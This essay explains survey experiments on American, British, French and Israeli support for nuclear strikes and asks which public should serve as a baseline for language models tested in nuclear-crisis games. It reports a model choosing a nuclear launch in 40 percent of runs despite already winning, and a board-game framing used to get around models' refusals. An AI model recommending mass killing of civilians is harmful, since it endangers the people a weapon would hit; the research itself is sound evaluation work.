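# National differences in public support for using nuclear weapons, and which public to compare a language model with

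## Why the choice of public matters when judging a model's nuclear choices

Political scientists measure public support for using nuclear weapons by describing an imagined war to ordinary people and asking whether they would back a nuclear strike. The share who say they would depends on the country, the details of the war and the wording of the question. More recently, other researchers have begun giving similar dilemmas to large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and counting how often a model picks the nuclear option. Both kinds of study produce a percentage, but whether a model seems more or less warlike than humans depends heavily on which humans were surveyed.

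In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising Alpha, a fictional nuclear-armed country, in the last round of a board game against a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Each model had to pick one step on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch), and Touchent ran each version of the game 30 times per model. The launch rate is the share of runs in which a model chose a nuclear strike. In a version where Alpha was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs. That rate is hard to judge without a standard to compare it with. Someone who thinks nobody should ever launch will find it appalling, but it looks restrained compared with a public in which half the people would have launched. Touchent played the game only with models, so the study has no human rate for comparison.

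Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Two international relations scholars wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and eight models chose among responses ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The share of answers that picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use, which they call the nuclear-option rate, was between 8 and 23 percent, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to grade against. The rates show which models chose nuclear options more often than others, but judging whether all eight rates are high or low requires a comparison with something outside the models.

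In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and argued that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. But people do not share one pattern, even within a single country. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, concludes that "there is no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war".

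Comparing a model's answers with people's requires a baseline, meaning a human group and the rate measured in it. Researchers who test models' abilities have already had to consider this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state the number of participants and their qualifications, because a claim about "expert" performance is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of expert is meant. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, doing the same tasks as the model under the same instructions. That is sensible for testing ability, but it leaves open which country the adults should come from, which matters a great deal when the question is about a nuclear strike, though it may matter little for a logic puzzle.

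### How a survey experiment works

Most of the human data that could serve as a baseline come from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a story or question to see how the version affects the answers.

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 adults read a short news story about a war in which the enemy keeps its missiles in a bunker under a mountain. Half of them, chosen at random, read that ordinary bombs would be as likely as a nuclear weapon to destroy the bunker. The other half read that ordinary bombs would be only half as likely. The rest of the story is the same. If 20 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second choose the nuclear weapon, the researcher can attribute the 15-point gap to the one sentence that differed, give or take sampling error. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be alike on average in age, politics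 and temperament.

Studies vary different details of the scenario. Schwartz (2024) changed only the country that fires the weapon, so some Americans judged an American strike and others a French, Israeli, Pakistani or Russian one. *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, varied the expected civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon within one study to estimate the effect of each separately.

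Random assignment makes the gap between versions reliable, but it does much less for the levels, the 20 and the 35 in the invented example. A bloodier story or a different set of respondents could have changed both levels. The Americans in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, for instance, came from an online platform whose members take surveys for modest payments, and the researchers asked for equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Someone comparing a model with a public usually wants the level, which is less reliable than the gap. Comparing countries has a related problem, because researchers can't assign nationality at random.

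The wording of the final question matters too, and studies use two measures that are easy to confuse. The preference measure is the share of respondents who choose the nuclear option over a stated alternative. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, respondents read about a costly ground war between the United States and Iran, then said whether they would rather continue it or launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The approval measure is the share who would approve if their government carried out the strike, whatever they would have chosen themselves.

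Measures of preference and approval can give noticeably different results for the same people. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) created the Iran scenario and used both measures. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, almost half of respondents who read that a strike would kill 2 million civilians and save 20,000 American troops preferred the strike, but 59 percent said they would approve of it after the fact. These answers are consistent, because a person can lean towards the ground war and still support a president who chose the strike. But someone quoting "American support for a nuclear strike" could use either figure, and the approval figure makes the public look more willing.

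A model that has to pick an action is in roughly the same position as someone answering the preference question, so its launch rate should be compared with a preference figure. The match is still loose, because Touchent's models had eleven steps to choose from and the Iran respondents had two options. The percentages also measure different things. In a survey, 40 percent means that 40 of every 100 people chose the strike, each answering once, while a 40 percent launch rate means that one system launched in 40 of every 100 runs of the same prompt. Variation between runs is therefore more like one person's indecision than disagreement among the public.

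### The nuclear taboo and the weaker tradition of non-use

The surveys began as a test of political scientist Nina Tannenwald's theory about why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) argues that a moral prohibition grew up alongside deterrence, the fear that the enemy would strike back, and helps explain this restraint. In her view, deterrence could not fully explain why nuclear states also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where it accepted defeat instead.

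The nuclear taboo is the proposed norm that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable whatever the advantage. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is a belief about non-use, not the non-use itself, so eighty years of non-use do not prove that it exists. Luck or fear could also have produced them. In her account, a taboo differs from an ordinary norm in its "absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness". People who hold it don't consider a strike at all, so they never weigh its costs and benefits. Tannenwald did not think the prohibition was that strong at first, and she allowed that countries may have internalised it to different degrees.

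T.V. Paul, another political scientist, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) objects that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states write military plans for nuclear use and have considered it in several crises. He prefers "tradition". In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul (2009) says that leaders held back because they understood how horrifying the effects would be and how a strike would harm their country's reputation, and that each decision to hold back made the next one easier. Such a tradition restrains states only partly and can give way under enough pressure, which a strict taboo should not.

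A true taboo and a weaker norm predict different survey results, although Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, more or less treat the disagreement as one about words. For them, the enduring public aversion to nuclear weapons matters more than its label. If a public holds a true taboo, hardly anyone should choose the strike in any version of the story, and making the strike more effective should not increase support. If it holds only a weaker norm, researchers should find conditional support, meaning a willingness to back a strike that rises or falls with its effectiveness, its death toll or the enemy's actions. A survey of one country's citizens cannot fully test for Tannenwald's prohibition, because that prohibition also works through leaders' consciences and opinion abroad.

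### From archives to surveys

The early research used historical cases rather than surveys of this kind. Tannenwald based her 1999 argument on four episodes of American decision-making (Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War), and Paul's book examines the nuclear policies of eight states. Schwartz calls such historical studies the first wave of research on the norm, and the survey experiments the second.

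Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested the nuclear taboo on the American public in *Atomic Aversion*, an early landmark of the second wave of research, and judged the aversion weak. Sagan and Valentino's Iran study, four years later, also surveyed Americans. They and Janina Dill only later extended the work to the British, French and Israeli publics, according to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of the field by Goddard and Larkin (2025). Other teams have since surveyed Russians, South Koreans and Indians, among others.

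Someone looking for "the human rate" of support for a nuclear strike will probably find an American figure first, because American researchers started by surveying their own country. That is no reason to think the American public is the right one to compare a model with.

The method also has critics. Experiments tend to find more support for nuclear use than ordinary opinion polls do. Battistelli and Farruggia suggest that polls draw out a detached, general opinion, while a realistic news story about an attack draws out a more emotional and immediate response. If they are right, choosing a baseline means choosing a kind of question as well as a country.

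### What a language model learns from

A model's training does not directly tie it to any particular public. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it in English. The collection mixes news reports, novels, strategy papers, history books and forum arguments, and many people outside the United States and Britain use English as their working language. Touchent argues that models pick up cultural associations from this material, but could not inspect the collections used to train the nine models. Even a complete inventory would show only what people wrote, not how a representative sample of them would answer a survey.

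Developers then train the model further, using ratings from people or other models to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers that rate highly. This can make its answers very different from anything in the original training text. When Touchent asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, whereas survey respondents have not been trained to avoid the question. Touchent used the board game partly to get around these refusals.

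### Three things a baseline can be for

Even when someone has picked a public and has a good preference figure for it, what the comparison shows depends on what they want to find out. They could have at least three aims.

Someone comparing a model with a particular public may want to know whether the model answers as that public's members do. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for values in general. It measures how far models' answers are from those of people in different countries, and finds them closer to answers from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. For nuclear choices, matching one overall percentage would be weak evidence of resemblance. If a public's support rises as a strike saves more soldiers but the model's launch rate stays the same, the two could match in one version of the scenario by chance.

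Researchers may instead want to know whether the model can predict the group's choices. They ask it what share of Pakistanis, for example, would choose the strike, and compare its estimate with a survey. This question has a right answer, unlike the nuclear choice itself. A model could predict a public's choices very well while hardly resembling that public. It could estimate 44 percent where the survey found 45, yet never choose a strike itself in a hundred runs.

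A model can predict survey answers quite accurately in absolute terms and still miss most of what distinguishes one group of people from another. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models' accuracy in reproducing survey answers with that of a crude reference built from the centre of the survey's own results. A model scores 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for doing as well as the reference, and below 0 for doing worse. The median score was −0.56, which means an error about one and a half times that of the reference.

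Finally, people judging a model's nuclear choices may want to know whether it behaves acceptably, which a survey can only partly answer. A majority in favour of a strike does not make the strike lawful or wise. The World Court found in 1996 that using nuclear weapons is generally unlawful, though it would not rule definitively on their use by a state whose survival is at stake. The rules of a game don't help much either. Touchent built the scenarios so that launching always guarantees a win, so a model that launches is correct by the rules but may be monstrous by any other standard. Public opinion can still be evidence of what people would accept from a system that advises their government, but then it matters whether one surveys the citizens of the country that would launch or the people the weapon would hit.

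These aims can conflict. A defence ministry could reasonably want a model that forecasts a rival public's support for a nuclear strike to within a few percentage points but never recommends a strike itself. A social scientist who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs it to answer as they would, including those who would choose to launch a nuclear strike.

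## What American survey experiments find

In their 2013 experiment, Press and colleagues tested whether Americans reject nuclear weapons as such or simply see no military need for them. Respondents read that Al Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site the United States could attack with either a nuclear weapon or conventional bombs. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version of the story.

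When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to work, about one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to about two in five when the conventional strike had only a 70 percent chance of working, and to about half when it had a 45 percent chance.

Fewer than half of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it was only as effective as the conventional one. This is evidence of some aversion, since people with no feelings about nuclear weapons should have split roughly evenly. But a 20-point advantage in effectiveness doubled support, which should not happen if nuclear use is unthinkable. Press and colleagues concluded that attitudes depend largely on military usefulness. Even opponents seemed to be thinking about consequences, since their main fear was a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or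 its allies.

These rates may not apply to other targets. Americans had little sympathy for Al Qaeda, and the strike would have destroyed a nuclear weapon that was being built. Sagan and Valentino next asked about destroying a city, which is a very different act.

### Twenty thousand soldiers or a city

They modelled their Iran scenario on President Truman's decision in 1945. In the version of the news story reprinted with *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Iranian jets sink an American aircraft carrier and kill 2,403 sailors, as many Americans as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States demands unconditional surrender and invades. The invasion slows. It will eventually succeed, but the president considers a "shock strategy" of dropping one large nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city.

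In 2015, Sagan and Valentino surveyed a representative sample of Americans about a hypothetical ground war in Iran. Continuing the war was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, and different groups of respondents compared this with different air strikes. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 55.6 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to continuing the invasion, and 47.7 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million.

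Another group read about a conventional attack that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 percent preferred it to the ground war. Since only the weapon differed, the gap of about 11 points measures how much the word "nuclear" put people off. This aversion appeared stronger in the 2013 survey, where about four in five respondents avoided the nuclear weapon when it had no advantage. But those respondents could choose a conventional strike instead, while those in 2015 had to accept heavy American losses if they refused the air strike they were offered.

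### "Under half" and "about 60 percent"

On the approval measure, support was just over 59 percent whether the strike would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million.

The same data on the larger strike can be reported as either "under half" or "about 60 percent". Sagan used the higher figure in Stanford News (2017), where he said the study's most shocking finding was that "60 percent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians".

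The choice of measure also affects how much the death toll seems to matter. Raising the death toll twentyfold reduced support for the strike by about 8 points on the preference measure but had no noticeable effect on the approval measure. This is probably because the approval question partly measures willingness to support a president in wartime, which may not depend much on what he has ordered.

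### When the war can end another way

The two-option question leaves out diplomacy, which mattered in 1945. Truman let Japan keep its emperor, who later said he would have fought on without that assurance. Sagan and Valentino therefore gave some respondents a third option. Under that option, Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, would give up political power but remain a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes (Preble, 2017, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*).

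When respondents could choose between this deal, the ground war and the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people, 41.1 percent chose the deal and 40.3 percent chose the strike. Adding the deal reduced support for the strike by about 15 points. Sagan and Valentino stressed that more than 40 percent would still kill 100,000 civilians even though the war could end without either the bomb or the 20,000 American deaths. They inferred that saving soldiers cannot have been these respondents' only motive. That inference seems sound, although some respondents may have doubted that Iran would keep to the deal.

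Preble suspects that Iran striking first also mattered, and that Americans might be less willing to support a nuclear attack in a war the United States had started. The choice of enemy may have mattered too. In a 2013 Gallup poll, nine in ten Americans had an unfavourable view of Iran, making it the least liked country on a list that included North Korea.

Americans surveyed in 2015 were much more reluctant to support the atomic bombings of Japan than to support a nuclear strike in an imagined war. In November 1945, 53.5 percent had supported dropping both bombs, and another 22.7 percent wished the United States had quickly used many more. By 2015 those figures were 28.5 and 2.9 percent, and 31.6 percent would have preferred to demonstrate the bomb first. Yet in the same year a majority chose to destroy an Iranian city in a hypothetical war modelled on 1945. Opinion about Hiroshima is therefore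 a poor guide to how people answer when a scenario puts American soldiers' lives at stake.

### Varying the number of soldiers

Sagan and Valentino had tested only one number of expected American deaths, 20,000, which is large for a modern American war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, varied the number. It reports fourteen surveys of 2,957 American adults, run in autumn 2024 with roughly 200 to 245 people in each. The expected American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one pair of surveys mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war. For each figure, one group considered a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and another considered one that would kill 2 million. In all but two of the surveys, the strike would prevent any further American deaths.

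Share preferring the nuclear strike to continuing the ground war:

| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Strike killing 100,000 | Strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned (2024) | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 (2024) | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 (2024) | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 (2024) | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 (2024) | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 (2024) | 50.0% | 35.9% |
| 20,000 (Sagan and Valentino, 2015) | 55.6% | 47.7% |

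The table shows that support was conditional, but respondents were much more sensitive to some numbers than to others. With up to 1,000 American deaths at stake, support was almost the same whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. A clear gap appeared only when 20,000 soldiers were at risk. Support for the larger strike then stopped rising, while support for the smaller one continued to rise. The comments suggest that people were comparing the two death tolls. One respondent wrote that "Killing 2 million people to protect 40,000 is not acceptable" but thought that killing 100,000 foreigners to protect 40,000 Americans was acceptable.

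The lowest rates come from the surveys that did not mention American deaths. The researchers added these about a month after the others, so respondents were not randomly assigned between the earlier and later surveys. The drop from about 22 percent to 14 percent could partly reflect differences in who took the later ones.

The strength of people's views also changed with the risk to American soldiers. According to the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 48 percent of those considering the smaller strike strongly preferred the ground war when the story did not mention American deaths, compared with 18 percent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. People who had ruled out nuclear use should have stayed strongly opposed regardless of the risk to soldiers.

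The researchers explain the pattern partly through psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less per death as the number of deaths grows. Prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains and losses, similarly assumes that each further death adds less to the felt loss than the one before. If the felt loss grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, preventing all of 8,000 deaths would be worth about 89 units. Cutting 20,000 deaths to 12,000 also saves 8,000 lives, but it would be worth only about 32 units (141.4 minus 109.5).

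Two of the fourteen surveys tested this prediction. Support was lower for a strike that would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than for one that would reduce them from 8,000 to zero. The researchers put the probability of a real difference at 97.5 percent for the smaller bomb and 85 percent for the larger. The result fits the theory, but it could also reflect the special appeal of reducing deaths to zero, or doubts about a nuclear strike after which 12,000 more soldiers would die.

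### Why the 2024 rates are lower

With 20,000 soldiers at risk, support in 2024 was about 10 points lower than in 2015 for the smaller strike and 12 points lower for the larger. Each 2024 figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance could explain some of the decline.

Differences between the samples are an obvious possible explanation for the lower support in 2024. Sagan and Valentino used a representative sample, while the 2024 respondents had signed up to take paid surveys. About 85 percent of them had attended college, and their average age was 41, younger than the average American adult. Older people and those with less education have tended to support the strike more, so both differences would lower the rate. The equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans probably mattered less. Republicans were about 23 points more likely than Democrats to choose the smaller strike, so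 replacing ten Democrats in every hundred respondents with Republicans would have raised the total by only about 2 points.

The scenarios may also have differed. In Preble's account of the 2015 scenario, the war had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. In the 2024 scenario, at least in the version with 100 expected deaths, many troops have died, but the only figure given is for the sunken carrier. Opinions may also have changed in the nine years between the surveys. Nobody has run both versions on both kinds of sample, so the lower rates don't prove that Americans have become more opposed to nuclear use.

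### How the list of options changes the answer

Later in the 2024 surveys, respondents chose again, this time among the ground war and both nuclear strikes. Among those who had first considered the strike killing 100,000, the share choosing a nuclear strike hardly changed, going from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. Among those who had first considered the strike killing 2 million, it rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent. In this second group, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the strike killing 100,000, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain".

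By the second question, both groups had the same three options, so their totals of 32 and 40 percent differ only because of the bomb they had seen first. The researchers assigned that bomb at random, and with more than 1,200 people in each group, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. An earlier question alone can therefore change the measured American rate by 8 points.

The answers of the 169 respondents who switched from the ground war to the smaller bomb also fit poorly with the idea of a taboo. When asked afterward how much various considerations had mattered to them, 49 percent of this group rated the feeling that nuclear weapons should never be used, "no matter the circumstances", as moderately or very important, even though they had just chosen to use one. For these people the principle seems to have been a real reason that other reasons could outweigh, which is closer to Paul's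 idea of a tradition than to Tannenwald's unthinking prohibition.

### The argument over wording and ethics

Political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery thought Sagan and Valentino had made Americans look more bloodthirsty than they are. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated a key part of the Iran survey with changes.

Carpenter and her colleagues first objected to the forced choice between attacking the city and fighting a ground war. When they let people answer in their own words, most rejected both, according to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university. Respondents instead proposed negotiating, withdrawing or bombing military targets, and many found it hard to believe that the United States would consider attacking a city full of civilians.

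The original story had also left out law and ethics. More than 80 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack, and those who agreed were less likely to approve of such an attack. So were people who knew of the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting civilians in war. These are correlations, and such people may differ in many other ways. Carpenter and Montgomery got stronger evidence by changing the order of the questions. When they asked about law and ethics first, respondents were much less likely to agree to the strike, whatever they knew or believed about the law. In *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter wrote that such cues reversed the original result on saturation bombing (the bombing of a whole city). This evidence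 bears more directly on attitudes to killing civilians than on attitudes to nuclear weapons.

Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen also argued that these surveys might do harm. In *Breaking Bad?* (2020), they found that asking people for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of the law. People who had just considered the bombing scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people who answered the legal question first. Telling respondents the results of earlier surveys could also increase their support for such attacks.

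Both pairs of authors continued the argument in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, where they agreed on the aim of finding out how such norms could be strengthened. Sagan and Valentino restated their results and said their conclusion had always been conditional, namely that most Americans do not treat first use as taboo "when provoked" and when soldiers' lives are at stake. They added that they had found the public's answers deeply troubling and had called for research on what might blunt these instincts. On that reading, a question about ethics that lowers support is the kind of remedy they had asked for, and is consistent with what they found without one.

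Both sides are partly right, because they measured different things. The forced choice shows what people will accept when every option is bad, and it rightly leaves out easy alternatives. Carpenter and Montgomery's open question shows how few people would think of bombing a city unprompted. The settlement version falls between the two, and it supports Sagan and Valentino, since two in five people still chose the bomb when they could have chosen a peace settlement.

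Carpenter and Montgomery have weaker evidence for their prediction that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Carpenter reasons that human rights groups and generals would bring up the Geneva Conventions. They might, but a president who wanted to launch would be arguing for the strike at the same time, perhaps with pictures of dead sailors. A survey that adds only the legal and moral arguments doesn't recreate that debate. Some respondents may also have rejected the strike because they had just told the researchers that killing civilians is wrong and didn't want to contradict themselves.

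Carpenter found further support in a 2019 survey by Sagan's team about attacking North Korea. In that scenario the United States struck first to prevent a future threat, and according to Duck of Minerva, 77 percent of respondents opposed killing civilians, whether by nuclear or conventional means. This fits Preble's suspicion that provocation matters. But the two scenarios also differ in many other ways, including the enemy and the number of deaths, so we can't tell how much of the difference in responses comes from who attacked first.

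The same influences can affect a model's answers. A model may suggest negotiating when asked an open-ended question about how to end a war, but choose a nuclear strike when it has to pick from a list. Comparing its open-ended answer with the 55.6 percent in Sagan and Valentino's survey would unfairly make the model look more restrained, because respondents could not choose to negotiate.

### Why people choose as they do

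The 2024 respondents also explained their second choice in their own words. Structural topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by words that tend to occur together, sorted 2,422 of these explanations into ten themes.

About 1,540 of the writers had chosen the ground war. Of these, 35 percent mainly wrote that a nuclear attack would encourage others, the same fear that Press and colleagues had found in 2013. Another 34 percent mainly wrote that it is wrong to kill innocent people, often adding that soldiers know the risks they take, and 12 percent appealed to humanitarian principles. Moral objections were therefore more common than the fear of setting a precedent, perhaps because the Iran story draws attention to a city's inhabitants and the Al Qaeda story did not.

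Among the roughly 880 respondents who chose either nuclear strike, the most common theme, at 35 percent, was that American lives are worth more than those of foreigners, a view known as compatriot partiality. Another 20 percent described a painful attempt to save Americans while killing as few Iranians as possible, and 10 percent wanted to end the war quickly.

About 18 percent of the strike's supporters mainly wanted revenge. Sagan and Valentino had drawn attention to such comments in 2015, including "Kill the cockroaches." Carpenter thought they had overemphasized them. In her replication, 12 percent of those willing to bomb the city wrote similar comments, and only 6 percent did when the question itself was open-ended. The different methods make these percentages hard to compare, but in each case most supporters gave some other reason.

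The reasons people give may understate their wish to punish, though. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* scored respondents on how many of eight views they endorsed, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that "Some people deserve to suffer". Those who endorsed five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who endorsed one or none. Some of them may have wanted revenge but written about saving soldiers because it sounds better.

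The researchers go further and attribute most of the gap between the parties to punitiveness, since Democrats and Republicans with similar scores gave similar answers. That is less convincing because the eight statements also cover abortion, gun control, the southern border and Confederate monuments, which already divide the parties. Only 2 percent of Republicans had a low score, compared with 57.5 percent of Democrats, so adjusting for the score is close to adjusting for party.

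Women chose the strike more often than men in all ten surveys that gave a number of American deaths and described the strike as preventing all of them, though more women than men preferred it only slightly. When the story did not mention American deaths, men were more willing to choose the strike. The researchers think women cared more about protecting the troops, which would explain both results.

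### The spread of American rates

In the surveys that used the Iran scenario, the share of Americans who preferred a nuclear strike to the ground war ranged from 14 to 56 percent. It was lowest when the story did not mention American deaths. The 56 percent came from a 2015 survey in which 20,000 soldiers were at risk and the bomb would kill 100,000 people. In the version with the settlement, the share fell to 40 percent. More people approved of a strike than preferred it, with approval reaching just over 59 percent.

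The range is even wider across the two main parties. Only 8 percent of Democrats chose the smaller strike when the story left out American deaths, while 61 percent of Republicans chose it when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. When everyone read the same story about 20,000 soldiers and 2 million civilians, 19 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans still chose the bomb. These figures come from groups of about 100 people and could be off by up to 10 points, but sampling error can't explain the 33-point gap between the parties.

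Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs, even though its side was going to win anyway, as the United States was in the Iran story. The model looks aggressive compared with the 14 percent of Americans who chose the strike when the survey didn't mention American soldiers' deaths, but restrained compared with the 56 percent who chose it in 2015.

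## The United States, Britain, France and Israel in one experiment

The American figures could be peculiar to the United States. Battistelli and Farruggia connect this possibility to an older argument about America and Europe, which the commentator Robert Kagan summed up as "Americans are from Mars and Europeans are from Venus". In research on the 2003 Iraq war, the political scientists Pierangelo Isernia and Philip Everts found that Europeans shared most American values but treated force as a last resort. If the same holds for nuclear weapons, most British and French respondents should oppose using them in situations where many Americans approve.

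In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran the same survey experiment on American, British, French and Israeli citizens. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use, the British were consistently the least willing, and the Americans and the French were roughly level in between. The countries ranked in the same order on willingness to target civilians, which suggests that the four publics differ partly in their readiness to kill foreigners in war and not only in their feelings about nuclear weapons.

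### A chemical laboratory in Libya

Respondents in each country read a made-up newspaper article about terrorists in Libya preparing a chemical attack. The headline named the target as Washington, London, Paris or Tel Aviv, depending on the country. The government could try to destroy the terrorists' laboratory with conventional weapons, which had a 45 percent chance of working, or with a nuclear weapon, which had a 90 percent chance. In the version that Battistelli and Farruggia describe, either strike would cause 2,700 casualties, while the terrorists' attack was expected to claim 3,000 victims.

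Suppose that all these casualties and victims die, so that both strikes kill the same number of people in Libya. The nuclear strike, with a 90 percent chance of preventing 3,000 deaths, saves 2,700 people on average, and the conventional strike, with a 45 percent chance, saves 1,350. The nuclear strike therefore kills as many people as it saves, and the conventional strike kills twice as many as it saves. Someone who gave every life the same weight would have little reason to strike at all, but if they had to pick a weapon, they would pick the nuclear one because it saves 1,350 more people. Anyone who still prefers the conventional strike must object to nuclear weapons for a reason other than these numbers. That reason could be the taboo, or the worry about setting a precedent that Press and colleagues had found among Americans.

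Dill and colleagues also varied how many civilians would die. In an invented version, the nuclear strike kills 5,400 more foreign civilians than the conventional one but still saves 1,350 more people at home, so choosing it means accepting four extra foreign deaths for each compatriot saved. One can think of compatriot partiality as the highest such ratio a person will accept, which would be one for someone with no partiality.

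Two features of the article probably raised support for the nuclear strike in every country. In the American headline, the Joint Chiefs, the country's top military officers, said a nuclear strike would double the chances of success. Battistelli and Farruggia list military leaders' opinions among the details that can strongly influence respondents. The threat, nerve gas, was also unusually frightening. When an earlier version of the study asked people in the same four countries which way of being killed was most terrifying, nerve gas ranked above a nuclear bomb in all four.

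Changing only the name of the city keeps the article's wording the same but can't make the story equally plausible in every country. Israelis may find an attack on Tel Aviv easier to imagine than Britons find one on London. Unlike the other three countries, Israel also refuses to discuss its nuclear capabilities openly, as The Simons Foundation's *Global Public Opinion on Nuclear Weapons* (2007) noted when it polled these same publics. Israeli respondents therefore had to imagine their government using a weapon it has never admitted to having. That could have made the strike seem less realistic to them, or more like the last resort they assume the weapon is for.

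### Different levels, similar reasoning

In each of the four countries, a majority or near majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than the conventional option. Support fell when the strike would kill more civilians as a side effect. Dill and colleagues conclude that categorical prohibitions on using nuclear weapons or targeting civilians do little to shape public opinion in any of these countries.

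If about half of a public supports the strike, at most about half can hold the taboo in Tannenwald's strict sense, which supports that conclusion. The share who hold it is probably smaller, since some who refuse will do so because of the consequences.

The four publics seem to differ more in their initial support than in what changes their minds. If a higher death toll cut support from 60 to 45 percent in one country and from 45 to 30 percent in another, the two publics would stay 15 points apart but respond to the extra deaths in the same way. If support in the second country instead stayed at 45 percent whatever the death toll, its people would be reasoning differently, perhaps because they had already decided on principle. Dill and colleagues found that support moved in the same direction in all four countries.

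This shared direction is more secure than the differences between countries, because researchers could randomly assign the details of the strike but not the respondents' nationality. The effects may still differ in size from country to country. A ranking also doesn't show whether Britons came last by 5 points or by 25, which would make a large difference when comparing them with a model. That comparison needs the British rate for the matching version of the story rather than Britain's rank.

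All four countries are also democracies with nuclear weapons of their own, so their publics may reason alike for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

### Putting compatriots first, and the wish to punish

Dill and colleagues found that compatriot partiality and retributiveness help explain why individuals answered differently. Retributiveness is the belief that wrongdoers should suffer for what they have done, even if their suffering prevents nothing.

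Researchers often measure retributiveness indirectly. In *An Eye for an Eye*, Liberman (2006) used support for the death penalty, and related it to public opinion about the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, because someone who thinks murderers deserve to die may also think a murderous government deserves to be attacked. Liberman expected such people to perceive more threat from states that break the rules, and to get more satisfaction from a war that punishes them. So a punitive person might support a strike in the sincere belief that safety requires it. Later studies have used a single question about the death penalty, three questions about retribution, or the eight views scored in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. These measures overlap, but a respondent who counts as punitive in one study might not in another.

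A trait can strongly affect whether individuals support a nuclear strike and still explain little of the gap between two countries. Suppose that in both countries 60 percent of punitive people support the strike and 30 percent of everyone else does. If 60 percent of people are punitive in one country and 40 percent in the other, overall support will be 48 and 42 percent. The trait doubles an individual's chance of supporting the strike, but a 20-point difference in how common it is produces only a 6-point gap in support. To show that retributiveness explains why Israelis are more willing than Britons to support a strike, researchers would need to show that Israelis are more retributive and that most of the gap disappears among equally retributive people.

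The French result is a reason for caution about this explanation. France abolished the death penalty in 1981 and the United States still has it, yet the two publics were about equally willing to use nuclear weapons. This doesn't refute the explanation, because laws are only a rough guide to opinion. But support for the death penalty is also hard to compare across countries. An American who supports it endorses something many states already do, while a French supporter wants to bring back a punishment that ended decades ago, which may take stronger feelings.

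Compatriot partiality has a different weakness as an explanation, because it is very close to what it is supposed to explain. A person who would accept many Libyan deaths to protect London is already putting Britons first. If asked separately whether British lives matter more, that person will give an answer that fits the choice, but researchers learn little from it about where the belief or the choice came from. The answer does help them rule out other motives, such as indifference to death in general.

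### The dispute over ordinary polls

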